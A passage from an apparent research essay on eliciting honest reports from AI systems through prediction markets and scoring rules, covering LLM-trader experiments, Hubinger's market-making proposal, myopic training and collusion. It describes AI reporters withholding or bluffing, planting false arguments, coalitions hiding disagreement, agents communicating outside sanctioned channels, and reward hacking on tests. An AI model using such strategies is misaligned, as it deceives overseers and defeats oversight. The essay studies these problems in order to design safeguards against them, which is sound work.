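Concealment was also more common when traders saw a summary of earlier results. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, and the gap between private notes and public comments was 15 words wider. The summary told traders that public comments had no effect on accuracy, which might have led some to stop sharing. It also gave them eight findings to discuss in their private notes, which could widen the word gap even if they hid nothing more. Galanis treats the change as an association because these markets all ran after the first wave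 and he did not assign the summary at random within a single wave.

### Do traders open up when they have nothing left to lose?

Comments were more revealing in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds after which a market could end, than in the rounds between them. Galanis rejects the explanation that traders were waiting for the end to disclose what they knew, because the peaks at rounds 3 and 6 also appeared in nine-round markets, where the trader who acted in those rounds still had turns to come.

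Galanis also checked what traders did on their last turns. In a nine-round market, trader 1 acts for the last time in round 7 and trader 2 in round 8. After a trader's last turn, nothing the others learn can reduce that trader's payment. The table converts his estimates into the odds of a more concealing comment, relative to round 1 of markets of the same length.

| Trader | Three rounds: only turn | Six rounds: first turn | Six rounds: last turn | Nine rounds: first turn | Nine rounds: second turn | Nine rounds: last turn |
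|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

If traders planned for their own last turn, the odds should drop on that turn in every row. Trader 1 became a little more open, but the change was statistically significant only in six-round markets. Traders 2 and 3 were, if anything, more guarded on their last turn than on their first. Galanis concludes that the models did not reason backwards from the end of the game.

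Galanis suggests that the traders instead treated rounds 3, 6 and 9 as possible endings because those are the three market lengths. But the sample prompt he publishes gives only the length of the current market, so it isn't obvious why a trader in a nine-round market would treat round 6 as a possible ending. A simpler reading of the table is that trader 3 was more open than the others on every turn. Galanis acknowledges that he cannot separate the two explanations, since rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belong to trader 3. The three-round markets favour the simpler one, because each trader's only turn there was also its last, and trader 1 still concealed much more than trader 3.

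The test of last turns is also less decisive than it looks. After its last trade, a trader neither gains nor loses money by making a revealing comment, so even one that planned perfectly could stay silent to the end. The behaviour of trader 3 in rounds 3 and 6 is better evidence against planning, because it made revealing comments while it still had an advantage to protect. Even then, a comment harmed the trader only if its trade had hidden the signal, because a trader that honestly moves the price from 0.25 to 0.5 has already shown the others what it knows.

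### The trades themselves

Galanis scored only comments for withholding and lying, whereas in the theory reporters withhold or bluff through the probabilities they set. Comments and trades may not match, as in one of his six-round markets, which had the Easy structure, the strategic prompt and a starting price of 0.5.

Trader 1 knew that A was a yes and correctly put the probability of "yes" at 0.75. It then bought 534 shares, which raised the price to 0.995 and greatly overstated its signal, apparently by mistake. In its private note, it wrote that this price was still below its belief. By its own estimate, the purchase had an expected loss of about £65, whereas honestly moving the price to 0.75 would have had an expected gain of £13. In its public comment, it withheld the signal and wrote only that its analysis pointed to a higher probability than the market price.

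The other two traders then bought 500 shares each at almost £1.00 a share. Trader 1's second and last turn came in round 4. It still put the probability at 0.75, which made its shares worth about £400, and it could have sold them for £534. It kept them, writing in its note that it wanted to preserve its options for rounds 5 and 6, in which only traders 2 and 3 would act. It therefore did not report its belief on its last turn, and it did not know that the turn was its last. The prompt gave the order of trading and the number of rounds, but each trader had to work out when its own turns would end.

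A model that makes such mistakes can push the price far from its belief without intending to mislead. Comparing markets of different lengths could help separate bluffing from error. Errors should be about as common in three-round markets as in longer ones, but traders gain from withholding only in the longer ones. If traders held back on purpose, their first moves should reveal less in six- and nine-round markets than in three-round markets with the same structure and starting price. The effect should be strongest under the strategic prompt. Galanis recorded every trade but does not report this comparison.

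His price charts show that, in the Easy and Medium structures, the average prices of the most capable January teams stayed close to those that honest traders would have set. This suggests little systematic withholding by these teams, although the charts combine both prompts, and an average can hide a minority of markets in which traders behaved differently.

The analysis of comments covers only the January models. The April models traded more accurately, but no one has tested whether they were also better at planning when to disclose, and AI companies have since released stronger models. A model that can read the others' trades and count its own remaining turns would be more like the reporters in the theory, and so would have more reason to wait. Other recent experiments with language-model traders address different questions. For example, Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions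 Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested whether paying interest keeps them trading when the answer is two years away.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Theory predicts that reporters will rush rather than delay when their signals largely repeat each other, and copies of the same model come close to this case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, traded under the LMSR on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer. The copies had no private information, and a fixed rule turned each one's stated confidence into a trade, so the experiment shows how similar their errors were but not whether they would act strategically.

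The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of copies and ρ the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/0.70, or 1.43. The market's performance was in line with this. With ten copies it chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy working alone, and markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did no better.

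The correlation of 0.70 is much higher than the 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found between different models. Begin and colleagues note that a test of misconceptions may inflate the 0.70 figure, because all the copies learned the same popular errors.

Suppose two copies each examine an update for a backdoor and are right 80 per cent of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.70 whichever answer is true. Under the LMSR with b = 1, the first to report has an expected score of 0.193 and the second only 0.024. The complementarity coefficient is 1.78, close to its maximum of 2. Neither copy would have a reason to wait, and the overseer would learn very little from the second report.

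Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. They compared the same models before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, so an overseer who chose the earlier version for its independence would get less accurate reports.

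Combining models from different families helped more than the other remedies tested. Their errors had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten such models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

If each copy holds a different piece of evidence, as in the experiment by Galanis, copies that share habits of reasoning are unlikely to correct each other's mistakes in reading prices. Eight of his twelve January teams consisted of three copies of one model. Teams whose members differed more in capability made smaller errors in the worst fifth of markets, but were no more accurate in the typical market.

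## What if reporters care about more than their payment, or act together?

A reporter that gains from what the overseer believes, or that can influence the outcome, may misreport even if it has only one turn. The proof that last reports are honest assumes that reporters care only about their payment and cannot affect the outcome. Reporters that pool their earnings will still make an honest last report, but they may have no reason to reveal anything earlier.

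### A stake in the forecast

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, give the example of a vaccine maker that trades in a market on how widespread flu will be. A public health agency buys vaccine according to the final forecast, so the company profits from a high forecast. In their model, Alice and then Bob each report once under the LMSR with b = 1. Alice also receives outside income that rises with the final probability, and Bob knows this.

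In the longer 2014 version, Chen, Gao and colleagues consider a case where Alice's outside income equals the final probability. The probability of widespread flu is 0.64 given strong evidence and 0.54 given weak evidence. If Bob trusts Alice and she reports 0.64 when her evidence is weak, she loses 0.021 on the report but raises her outside income by 0.1, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

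Alice can still convince Bob that she has strong evidence, but she has to exaggerate. If her evidence were weak, reporting 0.747 would cost her 0.1, which is all she could gain, and a higher report would cost more. Bob can therefore take a report of 0.747 as proof of strong evidence. That report costs her 0.028 compared with an honest 0.64, and Bob earns the 0.028 by correcting it. When her evidence is weak, she honestly reports 0.54. The final forecast then contains everything both of them know, even though Alice's report is usually false. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers take degrees that would require too much effort from less able workers.

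Such an equilibrium exists only if the highest number Alice would report in order to be believed is at least as high with strong evidence as with weak evidence. In the example, that limit is 0.827 with strong evidence and 0.747 with weak evidence. The condition always holds if the two signals are unconditionally independent, because being believed is then worth the same to her in both cases, while a high report reduces her expected payment less when her evidence is strong.

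It can fail for other signals. In another of their examples, with one choice of numbers, strong evidence implies a probability of 0.04 and weak evidence 0.02. When Alice's evidence is weak, Bob's is nearly always strong, and he will report either 1 or 0.02 depending on what he thinks she has. Convincing him that her evidence is strong is therefore worth 0.96 to her when it is weak, but only 0.04 when it is strong. To convince him, she would report as high as 0.66 with weak evidence but only 0.12 with strong evidence, so no report can prove that her evidence is strong.

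Even when an informative equilibrium exists, the players may not reach it. The flu example also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which Alice always reports 0.64 and Bob learns nothing from her. Chen, Gao and colleagues give several reasons to expect the informative equilibrium, but in this example Alice does better on average in the uninformative one, because her outside income has the same average in both and she gives up 0.002 of her market payment instead of 0.025.

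For everything to be revealed, Bob must also know that Alice has a stake. An Alice without a stake honestly reports 0.64 when her evidence is strong, so an Alice with a stake and weak evidence can report 0.64 and be mistaken for one without a stake. If the stake is large enough to make this worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals everything, however unlikely it is that Alice has a stake. Overseers of AI systems probably face this problem, because they can't easily check whether a system has a stake.

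The experimental evidence is more reassuring. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which half the traders earned a bonus for higher prices. These traders tried to push prices up, but the others knew that some people had this motive and accepted trades at lower prices. The market remained as accurate as before.

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who cares only about raising the probability, not about losing money. In equilibrium, this trader pretends to hold a signal picked at random from the most favourable ones. They propose limiting how far a trade can move the price. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that offset a reporter's stake in the decision, so that the payment and the reporter's gain from the decision together form a proper score. To set these payments, the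 overseer has to know how much each decision is worth to each reporter.

### Reporters who decide the outcome

Reporters may also control part of what they predict. Suppose two AI systems make up a review panel, and an overseer asks them what share of the panel will approve an update. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a game of this kind. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion. Alice reports first, Bob may report after her, and then both vote. The outcome is 1 if both vote yes, 0.5 if they split and 0 if both vote no. Bob votes according to his opinion if he hasn't reported, and whichever way pays him most if he has.

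Take the quadratic score, which pays each reporter for the reduction in squared error, and a starting forecast of 0.5. If Alice raises the forecast to p, she will also vote yes, because a higher outcome pays her more. A Bob who trades then has two options:

- He can vote yes, which makes the outcome 1, and earn (1 − p)² by moving the forecast to 1.
- He can vote no, which makes the outcome 0.5, and earn (p − 0.5)² by moving the forecast back.

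Bob is willing to vote with Alice as long as p is at most 0.75. If she chooses 0.75, the overseer pays 0.25 in total, of which Alice gets 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625. In *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Chakraborty and Das calculate that under the LMSR Alice would get 68 per cent of the total instead of 75.

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice does better to predict his honest vote. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that he favours the update. If he is certain not to trade, she expects an outcome of 0.875 and reports that. But a Bob who does trade would vote against her at such a high forecast. If c is the chance that he trades, her expected payment from an honest forecast is

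(0.375 × (1 − c))²,

while reporting 0.75 has an expected payment of

0.125 + 0.0625c.

The two are equal when c is about 0.046. Below that, Alice reports the outcome she expects, and an observer can work out her opinion from the report if her opinion affects what she expects of Bob. Above it, she reports 0.75, which reveals only that she thinks Bob is more likely than not to favour the update. The informative equilibrium therefore collapses once the chance that Bob will trade passes this threshold, which is less than one in twenty.

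When Alice and Bob share the profit in this way, the final forecast is exactly right because they vote to make it come true. An overseer who judged the market by its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though Bob's vote no longer depends on his opinion of the update.

### Forecasts that change the world

A forecast can also affect the outcome through the people who read it. Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely. In the paper's formula for the readers' reaction, the probability of a run after publication equals the forecast only when the forecast is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The table shows the AI's expected score under the logarithmic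 scoring rule.

| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.252 |

The AI does best by forecasting a run with probability 0.97, and making that forecast nearly guarantees a run. Proper scores give a higher expected payment for an honest forecast of a nearly certain event than for one of a coin flip. This is harmless when the forecaster cannot affect the event, but otherwise it rewards making the event more predictable. The AI's best forecast is also inaccurate, because slightly exaggerating an accurate forecast barely reduces its accuracy but makes the outcome noticeably more certain.

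A market scoring rule can strengthen this incentive, because it subtracts the previous forecast's score from the reporter's own. Suppose the standing forecast gives an accurate 0.1 probability of a run, and readers react only to the final forecast. The last reporter earns nothing by leaving the forecast at 0.1, but expects to earn 1.91 by moving it to 0.97, because the new forecast causes the run that was previously unlikely.

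Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score there are cases where the only accurate forecast doesn't score best. For questions with two possible answers, an overseer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a score under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as desired. The stakes must vary enormously between probabilities, though. With three or more answers, no proper score can do this. They show that a market's forecasts come close to accurate if each trader has little weight in it, but under a market scoring rule the last reporter sets the final forecast alone.

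### Making predictors compete

The overseer can instead ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. A forecast of many cases may lead to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases may have the opposite effect. In that case no single forecast can be correct, but a pair of forecasts can be, one with distancing and one without.

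A forecaster can still influence which response the overseer chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which 90 per cent of patients die without extra care and 20 per cent die with it. If an AI reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the AI's expected logarithmic score is −0.500. If the AI claims that 95 per cent would die even with care, the hospital withholds the care and so never tests that false figure. The AI is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90 per cent, and its expected score rises to −0.325.

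Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ s(pⱼ),

where n is the number of predictors, s is a strictly proper score, pᵢ is the forecast of predictor i for the action taken, and the sum runs over all the others. For each action, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast. If two honest predictors face a more predictable outcome, both of their scores rise equally and neither gains. If both falsely report 95 per cent, one of them can switch to the honest 20. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest predictor expects to gain 1.91 at the other's expense.

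Hudson proves that everyone being honest is an equilibrium under these rules, and that in every equilibrium the overseer takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. Predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about that action, but only a weak incentive to be honest about the other actions. Hudson also proves that no other kind of score achieves this if it treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike.

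In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, a neural network trained without competition learned to steer decisions towards predictable actions. Its forecasts became less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained with Hudson's score avoided these problems, and the score also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate decisions.

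The proof assumes that all predictors have the same information, but a market is useful because its reporters know different things. Suppose the current forecasts are that 80 per cent of the hospital's patients will die without care and 20 per cent with it, and the last reporter learns that the figure without care should be 90 per cent. Under the LMSR, the reporter expects to earn 0.037 for this correction if the hospital withholds care, and nothing if it provides care. The reporter therefore gains by also raising the forecast for deaths with care to 95 per cent, so that the hospital withholds care.

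Boeken and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't need competition: score a forecast only by its distance from the true probability, so that the forecaster isn't penalized because an outcome is unpredictable. For example, if the overseer sees two independent yes-or-no outcomes y₁ and y₂ that each have probability p, the penalty (f − y₁)(f − y₂) for a forecast f averages (f − p)². This average is zero for every accurate forecast, whether p is 0.5 or 0.99. But many questions, such as whether an update has a backdoor, give the overseer only one outcome to observe.

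### When reporters share their earnings

Copies of one model might care about their total payment instead of competing with each other. Sharing that goal is different from making the same mistakes, since copies with identical errors could still be rivals. All the reporters could also form a coalition and share their signals privately before the first turn. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, found in an August investigation that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other on an unsanctioned message board.

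Because the payments for intermediate reports cancel, the coalition earns

b log(final/initial),

whatever its members report in between. Its expected payment is highest when the final report equals the probability given all the signals. The coalition therefore has no reason to lie in its last report. It also has no reason to speak earlier. If the question is whether two coins both landed heads, it expects 0.562 whether it reveals both coins on the first turn or the last.

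This is true whether the signals are substitutes or complements. Copies that would race each other as rivals have no reason to hurry as a coalition. They could even report 0.01 until the last turn and then correct it, without reducing their total payment. If the overseer acts before the correction, a coalition with a stake in the decision can mislead the overseer and still be paid in full.

A small discount on later reports is enough to change this. With falling weights wᵢ and information deficits Dᵢ, as before, the coalition's expected payment over n reports is

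w₁D₀ − (w₁ − w₂)D₁ − (w₂ − w₃)D₂ − … − wₙDₙ.

Every deficit after the first report lowers this total, so the coalition does best by revealing everything at once. A discount could not make Alice fully honest in the two-coin game, where she could mislead Bob, but a coalition of all the reporters has no other reporter to mislead.

If an outside rival reports between two of the coalition's turns, the coalition is in Alice's position in the Alice-Bob-Alice game and the rival is in Bob's. The table shows two cases under the LMSR with b = 1. In each, the coalition holds two signals and the rival holds a third, and the rival interprets the coalition's reports correctly.

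| Question and signals | Coalition reveals before the rival | Coalition reveals after the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a backdoor? Three independent tests, each 80 per cent accurate | 0.319 | 0.219 |
| Are all three components of a backdoor present? Each reporter inspects one, present half the time | 0.203 | 0.281 |

The coalition loses money by waiting when the signals are substitutes, like the tests, and gains when they are complements, like the components. An overseer who suspects a coalition could therefore add an independent reporter that examines the same evidence, and have it report before the coalition's last turn. Adding a reporter with complementary evidence could instead encourage the coalition to wait.

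Paying each reporter separately by a proper score gives coalitions another way to gain. Suppose two reporters believe 0.4 and 0.8, and the overseer charges each a squared-error penalty. If both report honestly, their penalties total 0.40 if the answer is yes and 0.80 if it is no. If both report the average, 0.6, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72, which is 0.08 lower in either case. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) points out that such reporters falsely appear to agree, which hides the range of their opinions from the overseer.

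*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) describes payments that prevent this sure gain. Under these payments, a coalition's total reward depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average lowers the reward for at least one outcome. A coalition may still raise its expected reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) addresses that problem. Under a market scoring rule, coalition members who report one after another cannot make this sure gain, because only the last of their reports affects their total.

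## Do proposals to oversee AI through markets avoid the problem?

Several proposals would let an overseer pay AI systems for information even when nobody will observe the answer. None includes a proof that a system will reveal what it knows immediately if it reports more than once and cares about its total payment. The problem disappears only if each system reports only once or if developers can train it to ignore later payments.

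An overseer who asks whether a research plan is sound, or whether one model explains things better than another, may never learn the true answer. Payments must then depend on something else, such as a human's final opinion, the last report or a body of evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design by Srinivasan and colleagues that uses the last report. The market has a fixed chance of ending after each report, and the overseer scores earlier reports against the final one. Truthful reporting is then a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even though no one ever learns the answer.

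### One model predicts and another argues

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, settles payments on a human judge's final opinion. He proposes training two language models together, here called the predictor and the arguer. For a yes-or-no question, training proceeds as follows:

1. The predictor states a probability p_t, its forecast of the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
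2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes an argument meant to move that forecast as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability p*.

The predictor's reward for each forecast is

p* log p_t + (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t),

which is the logarithmic score with the judge's opinion in place of the outcome. It does best by forecasting that opinion accurately. The arguer's reward for each argument is |p_(t+1) − p_t|, the distance the forecast moves. For questions with many possible answers, Hubinger replaces this distance with the relative entropy of the new forecast with respect to the old one. After training, the overseer discards the arguer and puts questions to the predictor alone.

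The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event a market is about. If such a trader leaves a stable price alone, the price should already reflect anything the trader could do. Likewise, a stable forecast should be what the judge would believe after hearing every argument the arguer could make. Hubinger thinks this end point is probably better than that of debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge, because debate covers only the two most convincing positions. He accepts that both methods fail if the judge finds some false arguments more convincing than any true one.

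### How good is the judge's final opinion?

Experiments on debate give some idea of how closely a judge's opinion follows the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) started about half the judges with a correct belief and half with an incorrect one. Debate corrected human judges but had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

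*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, training teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped critics from fully explaining subtle errors. A market that settles on a judge's opinion rewards reporters for predicting or changing that opinion, so it has the judge's weaknesses even if all reporters report at the same time.

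Readers of Hubinger's proposal raised a different concern, about questions too large for the judge to check. One commenter gave the example of adding N numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, the judge follows only the branch of the sum that the debaters dispute, so the transcript grows with log N. In market making, the judge has to reach the total from the arguments, so the transcript grows with N.

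Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own forecasts, such as those for the sums of the first and second halves of the list, which the judge would only have to add. If the predictor is right about short lists, it will then learn to be right about longer ones. The commenter objected that the judge would be trusting forecasts it could not check, and that the citations could be circular. The predictor might support "8 − 5 = 2" with "2 + 5 = 8", and the second claim with the first. Hubinger thought a judge could in principle insist on simpler and simpler claims, and both wanted to see experiments.

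### Can the arguer gain by staying silent?

The same commenter doubted that the two models would reach the intended end point. If the predictor always forecast the judge's final opinion correctly, the arguer would earn nothing. The arguer could do better by choosing its arguments unpredictably, for example by sometimes withholding information.

Suppose the predictor and the arguer both see that a coin landed heads, but the judge does not. The arguer has one chance to show the judge the coin. The judge will give heads a probability of 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 otherwise. In one of Hubinger's versions, the arguer's reward for the last argument is the distance between the predictor's forecast and the judge's final probability.

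If the arguer is going to show the coin, the predictor's best forecast is 1, but then showing the coin earns the arguer nothing and silence earns 0.5. If the arguer is going to stay silent, the best forecast is 0.5, but then showing the coin earns 0.5 and silence earns nothing. In the only equilibrium, the arguer shows the coin half the time and the predictor forecasts 0.75. The arguer earns 0.25 either way, and the overseer receives a forecast of 0.75 even though both models have enough information to be certain of the answer.

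Hubinger replied to the commenter that an arguer that randomises to keep the predictor uncertain is not myopic in his sense. He wants the arguer to take the predictor as given and ignore how its own habits shaped the predictor's training. This does not solve the problem in the example, because an arguer facing a fixed forecast of 1 earns more by staying silent. But the problem depends on the argument being the last one. If there is always another turn, the predictor can stay at 1 as long as it expects the arguer to show the coin eventually.

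### Saving an argument or planting a false one

An arguer with several turns has further opportunities if it cares about its total reward. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and the arguer has an honest argument that would move it to 0.9. It could first make a false argument that moves the forecast to 0.1, then refute that argument while presenting the honest one. The table compares the total rewards if the predictor falls for the false argument.

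| Reward | Straight from 0.5 to 0.9 | First to 0.1, then to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Relative entropy of each move | 0.368 | 2.126 |
| LMSR, settled on a final opinion of 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Under the LMSR, the false step loses 1.390 and the correction earns 1.758, so an arguer that makes both moves earns no more than one that moves directly to the final forecast. Hubinger's rewards are never negative and are given for every movement of the forecast, whether or not the final opinion supports it, so the arguer is rewarded for creating an error and again for removing it.

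A predictor that has learned to expect such reversals will not change its forecast in response to the false argument. But an arguer can also gain by holding back true arguments for later, even if the predictor interprets each one correctly. Suppose the question is whether at least two of three fair coins landed heads, and only the arguer has seen them. If the arguer shows all three at once, the forecast moves by 0.5, from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. If it shows them one at a time, the forecast sometimes reverses direction, and the total distance it moves averages 0.75. If the reward is relative entropy instead of distance, the average total is 0.693 in both cases.

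Hubinger recognised that a far-sighted arguer might release its information in tiny pieces. He traces this problem to an older proposal by Katja Grace, in which a buyer pays a possible liar for each statement that changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano had examined her proposal and concluded that this problem made it unworkable.

Hubinger would save a copy of the arguer with each argument to expose planted ones. On the next turn, the arguer could question the earlier copy or inspect its internal workings, and earn a reward for showing the judge that the argument was a lie. Once the predictor has learned that lies are always exposed, it stops reacting to them, and the arguer gains nothing by lying. The remedy depends on these checks catching every lie that would otherwise work, and it doesn't address true arguments held back for later.

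### Training a model to look one step ahead

Hubinger's main safeguard is therefore myopia, which means that each model must optimize only the reward for its current step. He considers this an advantage over proposals that let a model plan within a whole episode, such as a complete debate, but not beyond it, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all, not whether its plans extend from one episode into the next.

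In the comments, Hubinger wrote that training on one reward at a time doesn't guarantee a myopic model, only that "there aren't incentives pushing against it". He would add a penalty based on the judge's estimate, made with the predictor's help, of the probability that a model is not myopic. He said it was still quite unknown whether this would work.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed and tested a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's action at each step to increase

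r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the weight on the future. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so a later reward cannot reinforce an earlier action. To keep the model useful on long tasks, an overseer adds to the immediate reward an estimate of how much the action will help later. The model then learns only those long-term plans that make sense to the overseer in advance.

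In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. Myopic training gave a lower measured reward but much better code. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a myopically trained model has no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

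In a market scoring rule, this would mean training each report only on its own payment. When the question is whether two coins both landed heads, Alice would learn to be honest, because her first report earns 0.216 if honest and nothing if silent. If developers trained her on both payments, she would learn to wait, which earns 0.347 in total.

Myopia is a better remedy under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) than in market making. A myopic reporter under the LMSR states its belief, whereas a myopic arguer in market making chooses whichever argument moves the forecast most. If a true argument would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and a false one would move it to 0.1, the arguer chooses the false one, even though it has no plan to overturn that argument later.

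Farquhar and colleagues give several other limits:

- The method removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee behaviour. A model may have learned to plan ahead from other data.
- It does not prevent a model from exploiting the reward in a single step.
- Exploitation over several steps can return if the overseer's approval depends on how the action turned out. In a market, this could happen if the overseer rewarded a first report for the reporter's eventual profit.
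- A myopic model may miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

Myopic reporters also give up a useful kind of planning. When the question was whether two coins match, Alice needed to disclose a little on her first turn to learn what Bob knew. A myopic Alice has no reason to do this, so the forecast stays at 0.5.

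### Forgetting the past is not ignoring the future

Myopia sometimes also means that an agent cannot see what happened earlier. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) write in *From Competition to Coordination* that market making allows for "myopic agents who are blind to past information", which they say prevents long-term scheming. But the motive to wait comes from later payments, and hiding earlier reports from an agent does not remove those payments.

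In the two-coin question, Alice decides to stay silent on her first turn, when she has nothing to remember. On her last turn, she needs only her own coin and the current probability. If Bob has left it at 0.5, his coin was heads, and she can move the probability to 0 or 1. A model without memory between turns could therefore learn this strategy if its developers trained it on the total payment, because training would connect the early silence with the later profit.

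Hiding the standing probability as well would stop Alice from profiting in this way, but it would also prevent her from combining her information with Bob's, which is the purpose of letting her report again.

### Market making with language models

Holmes made the first attempt to build Hubinger's scheme in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a project for a 2024 course. He showed that open-weight language models could play the two roles, but did not implement the training steps or evaluate whether the scheme worked.

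Gho and colleagues ran complete rounds of argument with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each test, the same model played both predictor and arguer. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The arguer then tried to raise or lower that probability as far as possible in one sentence, "without making up information". The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. No human took part, and the researchers compared the predictor's last answer with the correct one.

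The questions covered common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and moral judgements, including online dilemmas and two parts of a test called ETHICS. The baseline was the predictor's first answer, given before it read any argument. The table shows the average change in accuracy for each family, in percentage points.

| Family | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Everyday knowledge | Online dilemmas | ETHICS: common sense | ETHICS: justice |
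|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20.1 points on the justice questions, while Llama 8B lost 3.5 on the common-sense ones. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Medium-sized models tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8 per cent higher accuracy than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger improvement over its own baseline.

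Part of the gain could come from giving the predictor more chances to reconsider its answer. A comparison with a predictor that did so without seeing any arguments would have separated this effect from that of the arguments.

The experiment provides no evidence about withholding, because the arguer had nothing to gain by waiting. It was told to move the current forecast, but it received no reward and was not trained on its behaviour over several turns. In the sample prompt, it sees only the predictor's latest claim, reasoning and probability. Gho and colleagues state that they assumed good faith and did not examine deceptive agents.

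Their stopping rule could also leave information undisclosed in a market with far-sighted agents. The exchange ends after three similar forecasts, so it can stop after two arguments. An arguer that made two weak arguments first would then never get to use the strong one it had saved.

### Letting a buyer inspect the inspection

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, consider a buyer who cannot judge a piece of information without seeing it, but has no need to pay for it after seeing it. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, solves this by having a language model inspect the information and decide for the buyer whether to buy it, but the seller can still leave something out.

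In their example, an event has a probability of 0.1. The seller knows a striking fact that raises it to 0.4 and a second fact that puts the first in context and brings it back down to 0.2. If the buyer uses the logarithmic score and pays what the information seems to be worth, the seller earns 0.311 for the first fact alone and 0.044 for both. The seller therefore withholds the second fact, with no plan to reveal it later. If the overseer could observe the outcome and paid by the LMSR, a seller who knew that the probability was 0.2 would expect to lose 0.047 by claiming 0.4.

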